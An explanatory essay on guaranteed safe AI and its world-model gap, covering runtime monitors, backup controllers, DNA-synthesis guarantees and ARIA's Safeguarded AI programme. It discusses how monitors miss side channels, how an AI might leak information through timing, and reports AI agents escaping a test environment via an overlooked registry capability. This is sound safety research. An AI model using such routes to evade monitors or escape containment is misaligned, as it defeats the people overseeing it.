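A model that allows for ice all year makes the car drive slowly even in summer. The alternative is a less cautious model, with checks during operation that it still applies. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle validated under certain conditions must keep checking whether they hold, and work out how safety is affected when they don't. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that disables the AI when observations contradict the world model. Because switching off a moving car's controller is dangerous, they add a trusted backup controller that brings the system to a safe state.

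Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe one way to organise the switch. Older simplex designs needed a backup controller that engineers had verified in advance. In this version both controllers can be unverified, because a decision module checks each plan before using it. At every time step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate for a tenth of a second".
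2. The backup controller extends it into a complete plan that ends somewhere safe, such as "accelerate for a tenth of a second, then brake to a stop".
3. The decision module runs this plan through a model of the system, with every disturbance the model allows, and checks that the system stays safe throughout and can remain safe indefinitely afterwards.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
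5. The module carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest as the new backup.

The proof of safety is by induction. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, and the remainder of a safe plan is also safe. In simulations of F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks on their own caused a collision. With the black-box simplex design, 15 aircraft crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

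*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this design to answer the objection that guarantees may be feasible only over short periods. The advanced controller needs checking only a couple of steps ahead, to confirm that the backup can still recover. But in Mehmood and colleagues' version, the decision module has to check the whole backup plan, including what happens after the car has stopped.

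Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. Shorter periods help because new measurements taken between them can be used to correct the model or stop the system before a violation. Without new measurements, shorter periods do not reduce the total error. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, a period of 100 steps has a 99% guarantee, but 100 such periods in a row have the same 37% guarantee as one period of 10,000 steps.

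The safety proof for the black-box simplex design also depends on its model as much as any other proof does. Suppose the decision module assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7, but the car is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 m/s on a wet road where the coefficient is 0.4. The module will let the car continue until it is 29.1 m from the obstacle. The car then brakes fully, following the stored plan, and hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s. Mehmood and colleagues state that their method needs an accurate system model, and consider this reasonable because traditional control theory needs one too.

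### Measuring the model's mistakes as they happen

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) presents a monitor for robots whose world models may be wrong. The world model is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state. A second network, trained inside this model, scores how safe each latent state is. Normally a safety controller takes over when the predicted state scores too low, but if the world model is too optimistic, the scores will be too high.

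Their method measures the distance between each predicted latent state and the one computed from the next camera image. It uses the recent distances to set a radius around the next prediction, and widens the radius when errors exceed it too often. It then searches inside that radius for the state with the worst safety score. If that score is too low, the safety controller takes over, so it takes over more readily when recent predictions have been poor.

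In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. One of the three existing methods tested trains several predictors and treats disagreement among them as a warning. The predictors were all wrong but still agreed with one another, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter used the measured prediction error, which rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and steered the car away in time.

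In another test, a real robot arm tipped a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. The 480 runs replayed recorded successes and failures under normal conditions, with a sudden forceful throw, and with delayed camera images. The new filter prevented many of the failures in all three settings. With delayed images, the best other method prevented half as many.

In one simulated task, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the model, their filter's caution left more attempts unfinished than without the disturbance, though the filter still completed the task more often than the other methods. The method based on disagreement had the fewest failures there, mainly because it often stopped the robot from finishing.

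These results are good evidence that measuring prediction errors helps, but as Cao and Bansal say, they are not a safety guarantee. Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot causes an accident. With the settings for the real arm, the bound is 45% of steps plus an amount that shrinks in longer runs, and it holds with only 75% probability. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the safety controller starts intervening.

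### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can compare only the quantities it measures. A camera can show that a car has moved too far, but not that a program has leaked a password through its timing or that Rowhammer has flipped a bit. A monitor therefore misses side channels for the same reason the model does, unless someone has thought to add a sensor for them.

Detection may also come too late. Gentle braking reveals little about how much grip a tyre has left, so a monitor may not detect a slippery road until the car brakes hard. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m for every tenth of a second that detection takes. Some actions, such as releasing a virus, cannot be corrected afterwards.

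Finally, engineers also verify the backup controller in a model, and the condition that makes the main controller fail may make the backup fail too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup a model with weaker assumptions. Suppose the main controller assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.4 and drives at 16.6 m/s, while the backup assumes only 0.1. From that speed, the backup needs 140 m to stop. It can protect the car only if the monitor detects ice at least that far ahead, or if the main controller drives slowly enough for the backup to stop within the available distance.

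## Whether the gap defeats guaranteed safe AI

Critics and defenders of GS AI agree that its guarantees are about models, but disagree about whether anyone can build good enough models for the threats that matter and about what a guarantee is worth when its model may be wrong.

### Bounds instead of certainty

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. His main evidence is that no examples exist. A proof that a drone cannot crash would be valuable even without advanced AI, so if such proofs were close to practical, somebody would probably have produced one. Developers have invested heavily in self-driving cars, but none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

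Nora Ammann (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*) and Agustín Martínez Suñe, in a direct reply to Dickson, both say that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than GS AI makes. They point out that the guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm, and Ammann adds that the model must be sound but need not be exact.

This accurately describes the 2024 definition. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AIs will very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities.

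Dickson answers that a bound on catastrophic harm is of little interest unless it is very close to zero. Suppose any request to a DNA synthesis machine has at most a 1% chance of producing a pathogen. An attacker who makes 69 independent attempts could still have an even chance of success. A bound on the *average* request would be less useful, because attackers choose unusual requests. Dickson is right that modest bounds are more useful against accidents than against attacks.

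He also suspects that a model good enough for 50% confidence would take about as much work as one good enough for near certainty. Even if he is right, strong guarantees don't always need detailed models. A crude model of road friction supports a strong guarantee if the car drives slowly enough. Such caution reduces performance, and for some tasks the loss will be too great.

Ammann thinks GS AI suits domains with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She concedes that it does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also limits it to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that could do so might act through physics that its world model lacks.

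These limits exclude some of Dickson's own examples, such as a chatbot that provably never misinforms. Ammann argues that the remaining domains matter because verified software and secure power and water systems would limit the damage a rogue AI or a human attacker could do.

For an AI that might manipulate its users, she proposes restricting its output instead of modelling human psychology. The AI would have to supply a solution with a proof that it is the only correct one. It could then only give that solution or decline, so it could pass on at most one bit of information of its own choosing. But a commenter on her post pointed out that the time or energy the AI takes to answer could carry more information. The one-bit limit therefore holds only if the model includes those side channels.

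### DNA synthesis as a test case

Dickson treats the goal as proving that a given DNA sequence is harmless to people. For a new virus, he says, the only precise method is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

Ammann instead proposes checking whether any of the virus's proteins could let it into a human cell. Steve Omohundro says that he and Tegmark assumed a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and that they never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. The proof would show that a rogue AI cannot make the machine produce any sequence that isn't on the list.

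| Proposal | What the proof would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated body, as Dickson reads the goal | The sequence does not harm the simulated person | Whether real people respond in the same way |
| Cell-entry check (Ammann) | The virus cannot enter human cells by any route in the model | Other routes, toxins, and harm to crops or animals |
| Permitted list (Omohundro) | The machine makes only listed sequences | Whether the list is safe, and what people do with the products |

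The guarantee from the cell-entry check depends on a complete list of entry routes. A check that considered only pairs of proteins could miss influenza viruses, for example, because they attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of cells. Ammann would combine the check with a store of antibodies against each dangerous protein, and refuse to synthesise fragments for which no antibody can work. She says this is beyond current capabilities.

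Omohundro's proposal is the easiest to prove, because the proof covers a machine and its software and leaves the biology to the board. The board's job is still hard, because it would have to consider what people could assemble from permitted pieces. Scientists have built an infectious horsepox virus from synthesised fragments. Researchers would also have to wait for approval of every new sequence.

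Dalrymple and colleagues do propose the more ambitious goal that Dickson criticises. They describe an AI "bioengineering agent" that verifies that a given sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Its world model would be the relationship between molecular structure and disease, the science Dickson says is missing. Elsewhere they suggest the more modest goal of synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Dickson's objection is strong against the bioengineering agent but weak against these synthesisers.

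### Whether a guarantee makes monitoring pointless

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper but declined to co-author it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

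Threat modelling also relies on a model of the world, though usually an informal one. It takes less work than formal modelling, and people are less likely to mistake it for a guarantee. A formal model, however, lets people check every case it allows, which they can't do by working through a list of threats.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. He also complains that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue for feasibility, but current or near-future AI in general to argue for importance. This complaint has some force against Dalrymple and colleagues, whose examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Ammann is more consistent, since she bases much of her case for importance on the same kinds of systems she thinks people can model.

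Hatfield-Dodds also objects that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the braking car's guarantee holds only if the road has enough friction, and a monitor can help to check this. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for this reason, as part of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection. A commenter who works on GS AI accepts the layered view and adds that "guaranteed" is then a misnomer. That seems right, and Hatfield-Dodds has a good objection to the name, but monitoring is compatible with a conditional proof.

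He has also bet money on his view. Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI*, proposed designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from one of the 2024 paper's co-authors on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a design with such a proof and made at least three working copies.
- If the copies exist, experts who have seen the design may try to pick them until the end of 2027. He wins if anyone succeeds, and loses if credible attempts all fail.

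At those stakes, the bet favours him if his chance of losing is below one in eleven.

A lock is a good test because lock-picking exploits a gap between the model and the real lock. In a perfectly made pin lock, all the pins would jam at the same time when someone tried to turn it without the key. In a real lock the holes are slightly out of line, so one pin jams first, and a picker can set the pins one by one. A useful proof would have to allow for such manufacturing errors. If the lock survives, it will show that a proof about a small physical system can hold up against experts. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, the result will be better evidence about interest in the project than about whether it is possible.

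### Two general defences

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, which could be wrong, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. They add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it either.

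If every method depends on uncertain assumptions, that is no reason to prefer guaranteed safe AI to testing. Guaranteed safe AI does have the advantage of making its assumptions explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. But a test drive in the rain includes the effect of water on the road even if no engineer has thought of it, while a proof includes that effect only if someone put it in the model. Since proofs and tests miss different things, the argument supports using both, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

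The other answer, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that if AI can be dangerous enough to cause the outcomes people worry about, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, and such an AI must be able to predict the world well.

The inference has several weaknesses. An attacker needs to predict only the plan it chooses, and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 exploited a capability of the package registry that its designers had overlooked, without needing a complete model of the environment.

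An accurate model may still be impossible for people to check. If the AI's knowledge of the world lies in billions of numerical weights, a regulator still has no list of assumptions to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead model people as sets of possible behaviours, which gives up the accuracy claimed in this argument.

A model that only a dangerously capable AI can build arrives too late to protect anyone from that AI. Dickson raises this objection, and expects AI to help much more with proofs than with modelling and specification. Ammann replies that narrower AI systems can draft parts of a model and search for counterexamples while human experts audit the result. This is plausible for a power grid, where experts know the parts and how they behave. But for human biology, an AI system can draft a model faster than experts can determine whether it is accurate.

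### What Gödel's theorem provides

Omohundro argues more broadly that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, a formal proof exists for any safety property that holds. If so, a system could not be safe but unprovable, and the remaining work would be to find the proof.

The theorem is about axioms. Let $T$ be a set of axioms in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, and let $\varphi$ be a statement in the same language. Then

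$$T \models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; T \vdash \varphi$$

The left side means that $\varphi$ is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, and the right side means that $\varphi$ can be proved from the axioms. It is not enough for $\varphi$ to be true in the real world.

Suppose $T$ contains the braking formula and the axiom that friction is greater than zero. The car does stop in time on a dry road, but $T$ also allows a wet road on which it doesn't, so there is no proof that it stops in time. If an engineer adds the axiom that the friction coefficient is at least 0.6, there is a proof. But the proof assumes the world model, including this axiom, so it cannot show that the axiom is true of any actual road and cannot close the model gap.

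Omohundro's claim also fails for some software. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in its own axioms and does something dangerous only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe. But if they are also strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that its safety cannot be proved from them.

Omohundro has a better argument that does not rely on Gödel. He says engineers do not have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems so that proofs are feasible. This works for software such as seL4. For physical systems, good design can reduce the number of assumptions, but someone still has to check the rest.

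### What ARIA did with its programme

The largest practical test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme initially directed by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes the original plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. ARIA wanted to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

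In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded expectations, so many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would probably soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the money into a broader set of tools for modelling and proof.

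ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme later dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. That round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. The programme's web page says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. First-round projects would continue to their scheduled end. One team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to model even a narrow domain.

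Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and moving to physical systems as the tools matured.

ARIA did not give inaccurate world models as a reason for its pivot to cybersecurity, so the pivot is not a concession that the model gap defeats guaranteed safe AI. But it delays some of the best evidence on whether the gap does. Proofs already had a strong record in cybersecurity, in HACMS, and further success there would provide little evidence about safety proofs for a power grid or a human body.

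The thesis also supports part of Dickson's case. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, so people have to audit these carefully. Making proofs easier to produce does not remove that work and may add to it, because there would be many more guarantees to audit.

The current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites "Blue Teams" to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each team must state its threat model and assumptions, and a central red team will attack the results. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* gives a budget of £20 million, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each of three to six Blue Teams.

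These contests could provide good evidence about the model gap if the red team is allowed to attack the assumptions as well as the software. If the team must stay within each stated threat model, the contests will mainly test the proofs and the unverified code around them. The first round closed on 1 July 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), and the winners are still months from being announced, according to ARIA's programme page.
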